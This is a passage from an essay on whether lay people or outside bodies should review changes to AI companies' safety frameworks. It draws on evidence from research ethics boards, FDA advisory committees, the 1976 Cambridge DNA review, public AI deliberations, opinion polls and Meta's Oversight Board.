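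The objection that lay members are unelected is weaker when an elected government creates their seats. Federal rules require American research ethics boards to include a non-scientist, and the law requires a consumer representative on the FDA's drug committees. A legislature cannot vote on every amendment to every company's safety framework, so it has to delegate that work, but it can decide who sits on the committee that does it. The objection is much stronger against a committee that a company sets up on its own, because its lay members would have neither votes from the public nor a mandate from elected officials.

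### Research ethics boards

The United States has decades of experience with lay people on technical committees, because an ethics board has to approve any federally funded research on human subjects. The federal rule requires at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one who has no affiliation with the institution. *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, a guide from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, explains that a meeting requires a majority of the members, including a non-scientist, but does not require the chair.

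The rule is weak in other respects. One person can fill both roles, as *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* points out, so a large board can comply with a single outsider. A board could also comply with no lay member in the full sense, by appointing the hospital's lawyer as its non-scientist and a chemist from another university as its unaffiliated member. According to the US National Academies, two national advisory bodies have recommended that members of the public make up at least a quarter of each board.

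*The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (Lidz, Simon and colleagues, 2012) provides the most direct evidence of what these members do. Lidz and colleagues observed and recorded 17 meetings at large medical research centres, coded the transcripts, and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Of the 249 people at the meetings, 29 were community members.

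Boards usually assign each study to a few reviewers, who read it closely and lead the discussion. Community members were rarely the primary reviewer and hesitated to take on that role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those roles, though they paid more attention to confidentiality. They played a much larger part in discussing studies that the board had not assigned to them, where they talked more than other members about what the consent form told participants. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a non-scientific view of the study and its consent form more than they represented the community.

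Lay members therefore made a fairly narrow contribution. A consent form is the part of a study written for people without scientific training, so lay members could judge it from their own experience. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is the public version of a risk report, and a lay member might well notice if it would mislead an ordinary reader. A threshold for biological weapons has much less in common with a consent form. The coding recorded only who spoke and about what, so it cannot show whether the research became safer.

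Most of the scientists were fairly quiet as well. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012), by several of the same researchers, examined meetings at eight of the 25 American medical centres with the most federal research funding. The chair and the primary reviewers contributed a lot, and everyone else contributed little. A lay member's silence may therefore have as much to do with how committees divide their work as with deference to experts.

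*Factors Influencing IACUC Decision Making*, a 2017 study of 87 reviews by ten committees that oversee research on animals, found that community members raised the fewest topics in total and animal researchers the most. These totals do not show that the community members who attended were unusually quiet, because no community member attended at three of the ten sites, and scientists far outnumbered community members overall.

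Lay members' own accounts are mixed. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* reports a survey of 28 non-scientists on the boards of the National Institutes of Health, 89% of whom replied. Nearly three-quarters thought their main duty was reviewing the consent form, and as a group they said they took an active part and other members listened to them. In interviews by Sengupta and Lo, described in Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect*, 94% of lay members reported good experiences with the scientists, but 88% also reported disrespect or intimidation at some point.

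Part of the problem is that lay members' role is poorly defined. The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of ethics boards between 2007 and 2009, and found that they were unsure who community members should be and whom, if anyone, they represented. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) found the same vagueness across the literature. In one British study it covered, some members could not say whether they were experts or lay people. Another study compared non-scientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards, whose job is to speak about their own community. The non-scientists thought they lacked expertise, while the advisory board members saw themselves as experts on their community.

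This suggests that a lay member of an AI committee would do better with a specific question to answer than with a general invitation to contribute. But the evidence is limited. Tumilty and colleagues found only 38 empirical studies on who sits on ethics boards, 16 of them from the United States, and little evidence about which membership makes a board most effective.

The University of Utah has tried reversing the usual balance of scientists and lay members. Eight of the ten members of its Panel C are not scientists, and many have links to groups that researchers often leave out, such as refugees and prisoners. *University of Utah IRB*, an admiring profile by the accreditation body AAHRPP, describes a study that involved a potentially risky operation on healthy volunteers. The scientists were unsure how to explain it, asked to present it to Panel C, and changed the consent form as a result.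 The panel has also had more forms translated into Spanish. Even with a lay majority, the changes that the profile describes mostly concern what participants read. That may be partly because scientists and staff choose which studies to send to the panel, based on what they think suits it.

### Consumer and patient representatives at the FDA

The FDA's committees advise the agency on whether to approve drugs. Their members have to weigh benefits against dangers, which makes the committees closer to a body that would review safety frameworks. Most members are scientists and doctors, but each committee normally has a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public. Since 1991 the FDA has also appointed patient representatives, who speak for people with the disease the drug is meant to treat. The FDA can reject a committee's advice but usually follows it.

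The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) analysed 5,719 individual votes at 316 meetings between 1997 and 2012. After adjusting for other factors, it found that consumer representatives were 22% less likely than experts to vote for approval, while patient representatives were 34% more likely. The unadjusted figures below show the percentage of votes for approval, separating members with financial ties to drug companies from those without.

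| Member | Without financial ties | With financial ties |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 62.6% | 64.2% |
| Consumer representative | 55.9% | 69.0% |
| Patient representative | 68.2% | 85.7% |

The two kinds of representative understandably took opposing positions, since a person with an untreatable disease may accept side effects that would alarm a healthy consumer. Adding a member of the public can therefore make a committee more or less cautious, depending largely on how the seat is defined. On an AI committee, someone representing small businesses that rely on a model might favour release, while someone representing people who live near a likely target of an attack might not.

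Joseph Golec, who led the research, warned in *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers* that the sample of patient representatives who vote is relatively small. The institute's board of overseers included senior lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which had an interest in a finding that financial ties do little harm. The gaps between representatives with and without ties could also be due to chance. If ties made no difference, gaps that large would still appear about 8 times in 100, and the fuller statistical analysis found no significant link between ties and votes.

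A company can gain influence over a lay member without paying that person directly. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined how many representatives were active in advocacy groups that took money from drug companies. At least one representative had such a tie at 38% of the 234 meetings studied, which took place between 2013 and 2022. At 11% of the meetings, the group had received money that same year from the company whose drug was under review. Representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. The study did not measure whether the ties affected anyone's vote, but it shows that a person with no expertise and no shares in a company can still depend on it indirectly. An AI developer that paid for a consumer group's research could create the same kind of tie.

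The FDA has also had trouble keeping these seats filled. Its cancer-drug committee had no consumer representative in May 2025, according to the FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) Roster* (2025). Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* reports complaints from public-interest groups that many other consumer seats are empty or go to people with ties to industry, universities or patient groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* notes that some committees have no patient representative and that some patient representatives cannot vote.

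Some indirect evidence suggests that people from outside the dominant profession are readier to disagree. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, counted the words spoken by 536 voting members at 49 meetings. Experts who were not doctors, such as engineers, pharmacists and bioethicists, spoke about 213 fewer words per meeting than doctors did (the average member spoke about 1,250), but their odds of voting against approval were more than twice as high. These experts were all specialists, so the result may not apply to lay people.

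Patients who advise the FDA know what it is like to live with a disease, which the agency's scientists may not, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI-assisted epidemic. Lenhart wants federal agencies to appoint similar representatives for AI systems that make decisions about people, and thinks this would work best for particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications. She also notes that FDA patients, who usually advise on one drug or disease, find it hard to contribute on issues that affect many drugs or diseases. Safety frameworks mostly deal with such general issues, so lay members who reviewed them would lack the kind of knowledge that makes patients most useful.

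### The Cambridge review of DNA research

Lay people have reviewed a technology that seemed dangerous and that none of them had experience with. In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease, while others thought the danger was remote. The city council asked for a pause in the riskier experiments, and the city manager appointed a small board of residents to advise on whether those experiments should go ahead.

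The board included nurses, a doctor, a structural engineer and Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science who later wrote a history of the dispute. No member was a molecular biologist. The members spent about a hundred hours over roughly four months hearing scientists from both sides and discussing the evidence. At one session, they had supporters and opponents of the research question each other. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the national safety guidelines, with several stricter local conditions and a city committee to oversee it. The council made these recommendations law the following month.

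This case is the best answer to the charge that lay people will panic or be easily manipulated. The members learned enough to write conditions that working scientists could follow, rather than banning the work or simply accepting the universities' assurances. In hindsight, some of those conditions were probably unnecessary, since the feared epidemics never came and the federal government relaxed its own guidelines within a few years. But specialists had also disagreed about the danger in 1976, so the error was not unique to lay people.

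However, Cambridge was a favourable setting. The board had a narrow question about one type of experiment and could start from the national guidelines. Many eminent scientists lived nearby and were eager to rebut one another. The city also had the legal power to stop the laboratory, which gave Harvard a good reason to cooperate. A committee reviewing an AI developer might have none of these advantages, and the company would hold much of the evidence. Some of the Cambridge members were also highly educated professionals, so the board's success is better evidence about people outside a field than about a cross-section of the public.

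### Public deliberations on AI

Several groups of ordinary people have since discussed AI in a structured way. One, the People's Panel on AI, met in the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit in late 2023. Its members came from across England, heard from experts, attended public events about AI, followed the news from the summit and compared all this with their own lives. By the end of the week they had agreed on recommendations, the first of which was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The panel later advised a British research project on how to bring public voices into AI, according to UKAIRS, a research symposium.

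The panel showed that people without technical training could follow the subject, stay interested and reach a shared position in a few days. It is harder to judge whether that position was a good one, because the account comes from one of the organisers and the panel's recommendation, a global body with citizens on it, did not depend on getting technical facts right.

Later exercises were larger but had similarly broad topics. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government brought together sixty randomly chosen residents over three weekends to discuss how Europe should handle AI. The same year, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta published results from a forum of about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered a survey, discussed briefing materials in small groups, questioned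 experts and then answered the survey again. This design reveals more about lay judgement than a list of recommendations does, because it shows which opinions change as people learn more. But the forum was about how chatbots should behave towards their users, which most people can imagine fairly easily.

None of these groups had to decide whether a company should accept a particular change to a threshold, with access to its test results and to engineers who could answer questions. The Cambridge board did something similar for a laboratory. It remains a reasonable hope that lay people could do the same for AI.

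### What opinion polls can show

Americans have told many pollsters that they want someone other than the companies to check the safety of AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal power to block a risky one. In the same survey, 43% said regulations drafted by the industry mainly benefit the companies, and 9% said they mainly protect the public. Austin cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% said they would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and the construction of data centres to put safeguards in place.

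The preference holds when pollsters mention some of the drawbacks. In an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, reported in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found in June that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. The institute campaigns on the issue, but its results agree with those of commercial pollsters.

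Polls like these are good evidence that the public is not content to leave the matter to the companies. They are much weaker evidence for lay membership, because a person could agree with every one of these majorities and still want a public regulator staffed entirely by scientists. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products. The large majority for federal power to block a system also gives some support to the objection that elected government is the proper channel.

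Polls also record opinions that people have had little reason to think through. In the 2025 survey, Gallup found that 30% of those who favoured keeping safety rules trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who wanted to develop it as fast as possible. Some answers may therefore express a general feeling about the technology. Familiarity with AI does not necessarily solve this problem. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026. The researcher Katherine Ognyanova concluded from it that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

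A poll question about independent standards leaves out most of what a committee would have to decide. Respondents do not learn how large the remaining risk is, how much it would cost to reduce, or what would happen if a competitor went ahead. After a day with the evidence, someone who told a pollster that safety should come first might accept Anthropic's decision not to guard against theft by its own skilled employees, or might become more alarmed by it. To find out, a researcher would have to give people the evidence and time to discuss it, then ask them again.

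## What Meta's Oversight Board shows

Meta's Oversight Board provides the best evidence of how a company treats outside reviewers who disagree with it, which surveys and public panels can't show. Since 2020, the Board has reviewed Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Its members can overrule Meta on a single post, but they can only give advice on the content rules, which are Meta's closest equivalent to a safety framework.

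Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018. The company was facing scandals over the data firm Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook users' information and over its platform's part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. In a podcast discussion, Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino's *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (2026), Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer who sits on the Board, says that it began "out of utter crisis".

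### How the Board works

A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals has 15 days to ask the Oversight Board for a review. Under the Board's current bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), a committee of members chooses which cases to take. Staff then assign each case, normally at random, to a panel of five that includes someone from the region the post mainly affects. The panel can question Meta and consult outside specialists. It drafts a decision with reasons, and a majority of the full Board can send the draft to a new panel. Meta must carry out the final decision within seven days unless that would break the law. Meta also looks for identical posts in a similar context, but it judges whether it has the capacity to act on them.

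Panels can attach recommendations about Meta's rules to a decision. Meta must respond to these publicly within 60 days but may reject them. The Board can also write a policy advisory opinion, a longer study of a rule or programme. The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) allows this outside a case only if Meta asks, and limits members to the powers it lists.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million, according to the Board, and it cannot take these contributions back. The trust finances a separate company that pays the Board's members and employs the staff. But Meta selects the trustees and decides how much to contribute in future.

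Meta also chose the first co-chairs, who then joined it in selecting the other original members. The Board now finds its own candidates. A committee interviews them, the full Board votes, and the trustees appoint or reject those who win a majority. Members can serve up to three three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about a post.

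Amending the charter requires the agreement of Meta, most of the trustees and most of the Board. Meta can amend the part of the bylaws that sets out its own duties, but two-thirds of the Board's members must consent if the amendment would take away an authority the Board already has. Anthropic's LTBT has no such protection for its vetoes.

### The record in numbers

The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, eight of them from Meta, and issued 65 decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026). That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. It used a short procedure for 31 of the decisions, in cases where Meta had already admitted a mistake and reversed itself. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions since it began, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026).

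The Board had also made 317 recommendations by August 2025. Its annual report gives the following breakdown, which adds up to 315.

| What happened to the recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta partly carried it out | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this, or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
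| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left it out of its reply or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The Board's own staff do this counting. They record a recommendation as implemented only if published information demonstrates it, a stricter test than taking Meta's word. Meta keeps a separate tally, which covered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Both organisations would like the arrangement to look successful, so an outside audit of the figures would be useful.

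By August 2025, there was published evidence that Meta had fully or partly implemented only about a third of the Board's recommendations. The Board's headline figure of 74% also includes recommendations that Meta is working on or reports that it already follows. Yoshino and Lemos, who are both Board members, write that Meta has adopted roughly 75% in whole or in part, by the Board's count, but the breakdown does not support that wording.

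The totals also count a minor clarification the same as a major change. One recommendation led Meta to label images and videos made or altered with AI, and over 29 days in October 2024 users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook alone. Another led Meta to let people who break certain rules for the first time avoid a penalty by completing a short exercise, which nearly 3 million users began within three months. A third ended a near-blanket ban on calling people Meta had designated as dangerous "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr". Widely viewed posts containing the word then rose by 19.5%, although news from the Middle East may explain part of the rise. The Board had no power to order any of these changes, so advice can achieve something when the company is willing to follow it.

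### The cross-check programme

The Board's most serious dispute with Meta over information concerned cross-check, Meta's system for avoiding moderation mistakes on important accounts. Meta usually takes down an ordinary user's post when it finds that the post breaks its rules. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up during as many as four additional stages of review. The programme covered politicians, celebrities and journalists, and had grown to 5.8 million users, according to CNN's *Facebook kept its own oversight board in the dark*.

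These reviews took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post waited 222 days. In the best-known case, the footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent, and users reportedly viewed it 56 million times before Meta removed it.

The Board learned about cross-check in early 2021, while it was deciding whether Meta had been right to suspend Donald Trump's accounts. Meta's materials for the case did not mention the system, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. Meta described it only when the Board asked whether the accounts had received any different treatment. In its ruling that May, the Board recommended that Meta explain the system and report how its error rate compared with that of ordinary moderation.

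In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, which described cross-check as exempting the company's most influential users from the normal process. The Board demanded an explanation and received a briefing the next day. It concluded that the Facebook team responsible for providing information had "not been fully forthcoming", sometimes leaving out relevant facts and sometimes giving incomplete information. Haugen said the company had repeatedly lied to the Board. On September 28, Meta announced in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it would ask the Board for an advisory opinion.

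The Board then asked Meta 74 questions. Meta answered 58 fully, 11 partly and five not at all, and some answers took months. In its December 2022 opinion, the Board found that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. Meta had not shown that it tracked whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate, although the Board had asked for error rates 19 months earlier. Meta relied instead on the share of flagged posts that later reviewers cleared, which had ranged from 30% to 90% over the previous year. When the share was 30%, seven in ten of the posts under review broke the rules and had stayed visible during the review.

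The opinion contained 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to change the programme but did not agree to disclose who was in it, according to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*.

The Board eventually obtained and published a good deal of information, including waiting times by country and a stage-by-stage account of the reviews, but it got most of this after a leak had embarrassed Meta. Its formal right to information was weak. The charter obliges Meta to supply information that is "reasonably required", but the bylaws let Meta decide what that covers. Meta can also refuse for technical, legal, privacy or safety reasons, and the bylaws provide no independent ruling on whether a refusal is justified. An AI developer with the same discretion could withhold an unfavourable test result from a reviewing body, which might never learn that the test was run.

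The Board's knowledge of cross-check has remained useful. In October 2026, Meta wrongly removed the accounts of activists in the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. The Board could point out that the accounts should have been in cross-check, which would probably have prevented the error, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026).

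### The January 2025 rewrite

On January 7, 2025, Meta changed the rules that the Board helps to apply. It announced the end of its US fact-checking programme, eased limits on discussion of subjects such as immigration and gender identity, and stopped searching proactively for less severe violations. As a result, posts that call gay people mentally ill may go unflagged unless a user reports them, according to BOOM's *Meta Made Sweeping Moderation Changes ‘hastily’, Says Oversight Board*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that years of strict moderation had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship.

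Meta did not need the Board's approval, and neither the charter nor the bylaws required it to consult the Board first. It is less clear whether Meta privately warned the members. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, published in April, the Board objected that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had published nothing about whether or how it had studied their effects on human rights beforehand. These objections suggest that the members had no meaningful part in the decision, but the Board did not say that Meta had told them nothing.

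The Board's first reaction had been friendlier. Tech Policy Press' *How Meta Turned Its Back on Human Rights* called that reaction an "ill-considered quasi-endorsement" and argued that the Board should have analysed all the changes before welcoming any of them. By April the Board was urging Meta to assess the changes' possible harm, which Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* described as a sharp rebuke. The Board issued 17 recommendations. It could not open an inquiry into the rewrite itself, so it responded through rulings on particular posts, even though the new rules had not affected the outcome of any of those cases.

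In the United States, Meta was replacing fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to other people's posts. In November 2025 it asked the Board what to consider before introducing the system in other countries. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Board published its opinion in March 2026. The Board advised Meta to exclude or be very cautious about repressive states, regions at war and countries approaching major elections. It also doubted that the notes could be Meta's main defence against misinformation, since they appear late and few of them reach users. The Board therefore had a chance to influence the expansion before it happened, but Meta had not sought a formal opinion of this kind before ending fact-checking for Americans.

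When Meta rewrites its rules, it also affects the Board's binding rulings, because the charter requires members to judge decisions against Meta's own policies and values. Members also apply international human rights law, which Meta cannot change. But if they find a rule conflicts with that law, they can only recommend that Meta change the rule.

### Defenders and critics

Yoshino defends the Board mainly for its advice. Before he joined, he repeatedly asked whether its decisions would be binding, because he did not want to be a "heat shield" for Meta. He now thinks the recommendations have had more effect than the rulings. Many of the posts that reach the Board involve obvious errors that Meta would have corrected if anyone had looked properly, while recommendations address why such errors occur. He says members have only a "keyhole" view into Meta, but that this is far more than anyone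 else outside the company has.

Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation from inside the company, offers some support for this in her discussion with Frazier and colleagues. She says that senior people at Meta who had tried to kill the project later came to value it, partly because the Board did difficult thinking for the policy staff. Her account rests on private conversations, and the change of mind she describes could mean either that the Board improves Meta's decisions or that it rarely obstructs anything the company badly wants.

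At least one ruling could have been expensive for Meta. In 2023 the Board ordered it to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents. Board members feared that he would block Facebook in the country. Meta removed the video but refused to follow the Board's accompanying recommendation to suspend his account.

Critics say that the remit leaves out too much. In mid-2022, about a third of the content in cross-check could not reach the Board. Meta can also leave a recommendation on general policy unimplemented for years. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election safeguards worked. In October 2026 the Board was still complaining that Meta had not done so, according to Exame's *Comitê da Meta diz estar preocupado com 'falhas recorrentes'* (2026). The Board has acknowledged "frustrations" and times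 when it did not have the impact it hoped for, as eNCA's *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work* reports.

The Board is also slow. It can take 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. In August 2026 it ruled on a video that a news organisation had posted the previous November, which showed a woman confronting a man who had allegedly tried to grope her on a bus in India. The Board has an expedited procedure with a 30-day limit, so some of the delay is due to choice and staffing.

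Critics have good reason to worry about company funding, though so far the danger is that Meta will shrink the Board rather than buy its approval. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the budget significantly, might stop paying after 2028, and was referring fewer cases and policy questions. The next month, co-chair Paolo Carozza announced new money to keep the Board running through 2028 in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, and Reuters put the amount at $13 million. Members can criticise Meta without risking the money already in the trust, and in October they did so over its conduct in the Brazilian and American elections. But a company that funds its overseer a few years at a time can let it shrink without breaking any promise.

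Yoshino rejects the charge that the Board protects Meta from regulation, and says he has seen no evidence that it slowed the EU's Digital Services Act or other laws. His answer is reasonable but limited, since it would be hard to detect cases where legislators proposed no law because the Board seemed to be handling the problem.

### What carries over to AI safety frameworks

The Board's most useful features are fairly easy to copy. Meta cannot change the documents that set out the Board's powers on its own, and it must respond publicly to the Board's published advice. The Board lacks the LTBT's right to be consulted before an amendment. A body that also had this right would learn of changes in advance and could show the public what it had advised and how the company had replied. It still could not stop a change if the company was willing to accept the criticism.

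Individual cases can also expose problems with general rules. The Indian video case and a similar one from Brazil revealed gaps between Meta's public policies and its internal guidance for moderators, according to NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta*. If an oversight body examined a few decisions to release AI models as well as the text of the framework, it might similarly find that staff read a threshold more loosely than the public would.

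The appeals system is much harder to transfer. People know when their posts disappear and can appeal, and hundreds of thousands a year do. If a developer raises the threshold for safeguards against biological weapons, nobody is notified, and the people most at risk have no particular decision to appeal against. Review after the event works tolerably well for most posts because Meta can restore them within a week, though perhaps too late to matter in an election. It would be a poor check on a decision to raise a safeguard threshold, because a developer cannot recall a model once someone has stolen it.

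The Board can also apply an outside standard, international human rights law, which leaves plenty to argue about but has been developed by governments and courts over decades. No comparable body of law covers how much risk of a catastrophe a company may impose, so the reviewers of a safety framework would have to answer more of that question themselves. They would also need to understand technical evidence better than most disputes over posts require.

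A body shared by several developers might have trouble getting them to join. Meta hoped that other platforms would join its Board, but none did. According to Yoshino, rivals worried about confidentiality, did not want Meta to take the credit, and could read the published decisions without paying. Several platforms told Klonick that their reputations were not bad enough for them to need such a board. Yoshino and Lemos nevertheless urge AI companies to create independent bodies of their own before a disaster forces them to.

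The Board's experience provides little evidence about lay members. The charter requires familiarity with digital content and its governance, which would exclude most of the public, and Yoshino went through what seemed to him about 12 rounds of interviews. According to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*, his colleagues include Alan Rusbridger, a former newspaper editor, and Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark. Members like these may find it easier than a randomly chosen citizen to criticise a powerful company in public, since they have reputations and other work. Ordinary users take part mainly by submitting appeals and comments, and those who comment are not representative of the people affected. Of the 87 public comments on cross-check, 55 came from the United States and Canada, and only three from sub-Saharan Africa.

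## Proposed bodies and where they would sit

Most proposals for independent oversight of AI developers would not have lay people review changes to safety frameworks. They mainly call for outsiders, usually specialists or well-known public figures, to test models, audit companies or rule on particular decisions. The law scholar Kevin Frazier's proposal for a council of randomly chosen people comes closest to lay review of framework changes. The others would need to be adapted for that purpose.

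A reviewing body could belong to one company, serve the whole industry, or get its powers from a government. This choice affects how soon the body could start work, what it could make a company do, what it could see, and who could weaken it.

| Location | Speed | Legal force | Access to evidence | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Could start within months | Only what the company signs away | Can be close, but on the company's terms | The company, through money and appointments |
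| The industry | Could start once the main companies agree | Contracts among members, unless a law makes membership compulsory | Whatever members agree to provide | The members, which pay for it and choose its leaders |
| Government | Usually has to wait for a law | Can bind every developer | Can be a legal right | Politicians, and the companies that lobby them |

### Bodies attached to one company

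In June 2026 Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to supplement slow legislation with stronger self-governance. Yoshino and Lemos replied in July with a proposal based on their experience as members of Meta's Oversight Board. They want leading AI companies to consider independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. Each body would control its own membership, recruit from many countries and cultures, and have funding that the company could not take back. Some of its decisions would bind the company and others would be advice, but the company would have to respond publicly to both.

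A body like this would get its legal force from documents the company signs, such as a charter and a trust deed, so it would not have to wait for a legislature. Yoshino and Lemos agree that legislation is necessary, but they expect companies to have moved on to the next generation of technology by the time legislators have dealt with the last one.

Their proposal does not mention changes to safety frameworks, but it requires the body to apply standards that are "beyond the company's power to change out of day-to-day convenience". A company's own standards can qualify if it has committed to them in advance. A framework that the company's board can amend at any time would not meet this requirement, so a body that judged a developer by its framework would also need some control over amendments. An exact copy of Meta's Oversight Board would not have that control.

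The membership would need adapting too. Yoshino and Lemos want overseers to be representative of different regions and cultures, but a panel of judges and professors from five continents could meet that requirement. They call Anthropic's LTBT innovative and object to its secrecy and one-year terms, but not to its lack of ordinary citizens.

In September, another Board member, Nossel (2026), drew on the same experience in *Tying Tech to the Mast* to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A company that gave an outside body a veto over framework changes would similarly bind itself in advance, so that the body could stop it from loosening a safeguard if a competitor pulled ahead.

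Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework shows why giving a reviewing body a veto over changes is difficult. A veto could have preserved a promise that Anthropic had come to see as potentially harmful. The body would have to judge whether a company had a good reason for wanting to be released from a commitment, rather than refuse every request, because circumstances change.

On October 1, the whole Oversight Board addressed an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), to the people building AI. The Board's members know better than most how a company treats an overseer, but they also have an interest in seeing their own oversight model succeed.

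Some critics doubt that good design can fix the problems of a body that a company creates. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* dismisses AI ethics boards and stakeholder round tables as window dressing that leaves the organisers in complete control of the outcome. This criticism is too sweeping for a body with irrevocable funding and binding powers, but the company decides whether to grant those. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* more usefully argues that people disagree about what the public interest requires, so companies' arrangements for serving it should be open to public challenge. If a panel publishes its reasons, outsiders can challenge the panel as well as the company.

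#### User councils

A company could also recruit a council from among its users. Facebook went much further in 2009, when it began letting all its users vote on changes to its main terms and privacy rules and promised to follow the result if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 668,000 people voted on a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Around 88% voted against, but Facebook had about a billion users, so turnout was nearly 300 million short of the threshold and the company went ahead.

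A small council would not have the turnout problem, but the developer might still be able to change the council's rules, as Facebook could with the rules that gave its users a veto. Users are also an odd group to ask about catastrophic risk, because they benefit directly from a more capable model, while an epidemic started with its help would also kill people who had never used it. A user council would be better suited to questions such as privacy or how a model responds to someone in distress, which most safety frameworks do not cover.

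Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may currently be better placed than elected leaders to organise a worldwide deliberation on AI. It concedes that unrepresentative participants would limit the result's legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because women won the vote by putting pressure on governments that needed their cooperation, while people left out of a company's consultation have much less to bargain with.

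#### Worker representation

The Belgian sociologist Isabelle Ferreras proposes a more radical way to share power inside companies in her 2017 book *Firms as Political Entities*. She compares a company to a state in which only property owners can vote. Under her plan, employees would elect a second chamber alongside the one that represents investors, and major decisions would need a majority in both. Anthropic's board approves every change to the company's framework, so a workers' chamber there could veto those changes if they counted as major decisions.

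Employees would have better access than any outside panel. They run the tests and know when a deadline has cut one short. Some already disagree with their managers about risk. In November 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quoted a New York Times article about Anthropic employees who had begun asking whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors continued. Amodei shut the suggestion down. If those employees had had their own chamber, they could have asked their representatives to press it.

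But employees of an AI developer are stakeholder representatives, not lay members. Many own shares in the company, so a delay that protects the public may cost them money. American law does not require companies to give workers seats on their boards. In Germany, employees elect half of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 workers, but the chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. An AI company could adopt Ferreras's plan voluntarily, but the plan would still give the public no seat, and it would require investors to give up a good deal of power.

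### An industry-wide body

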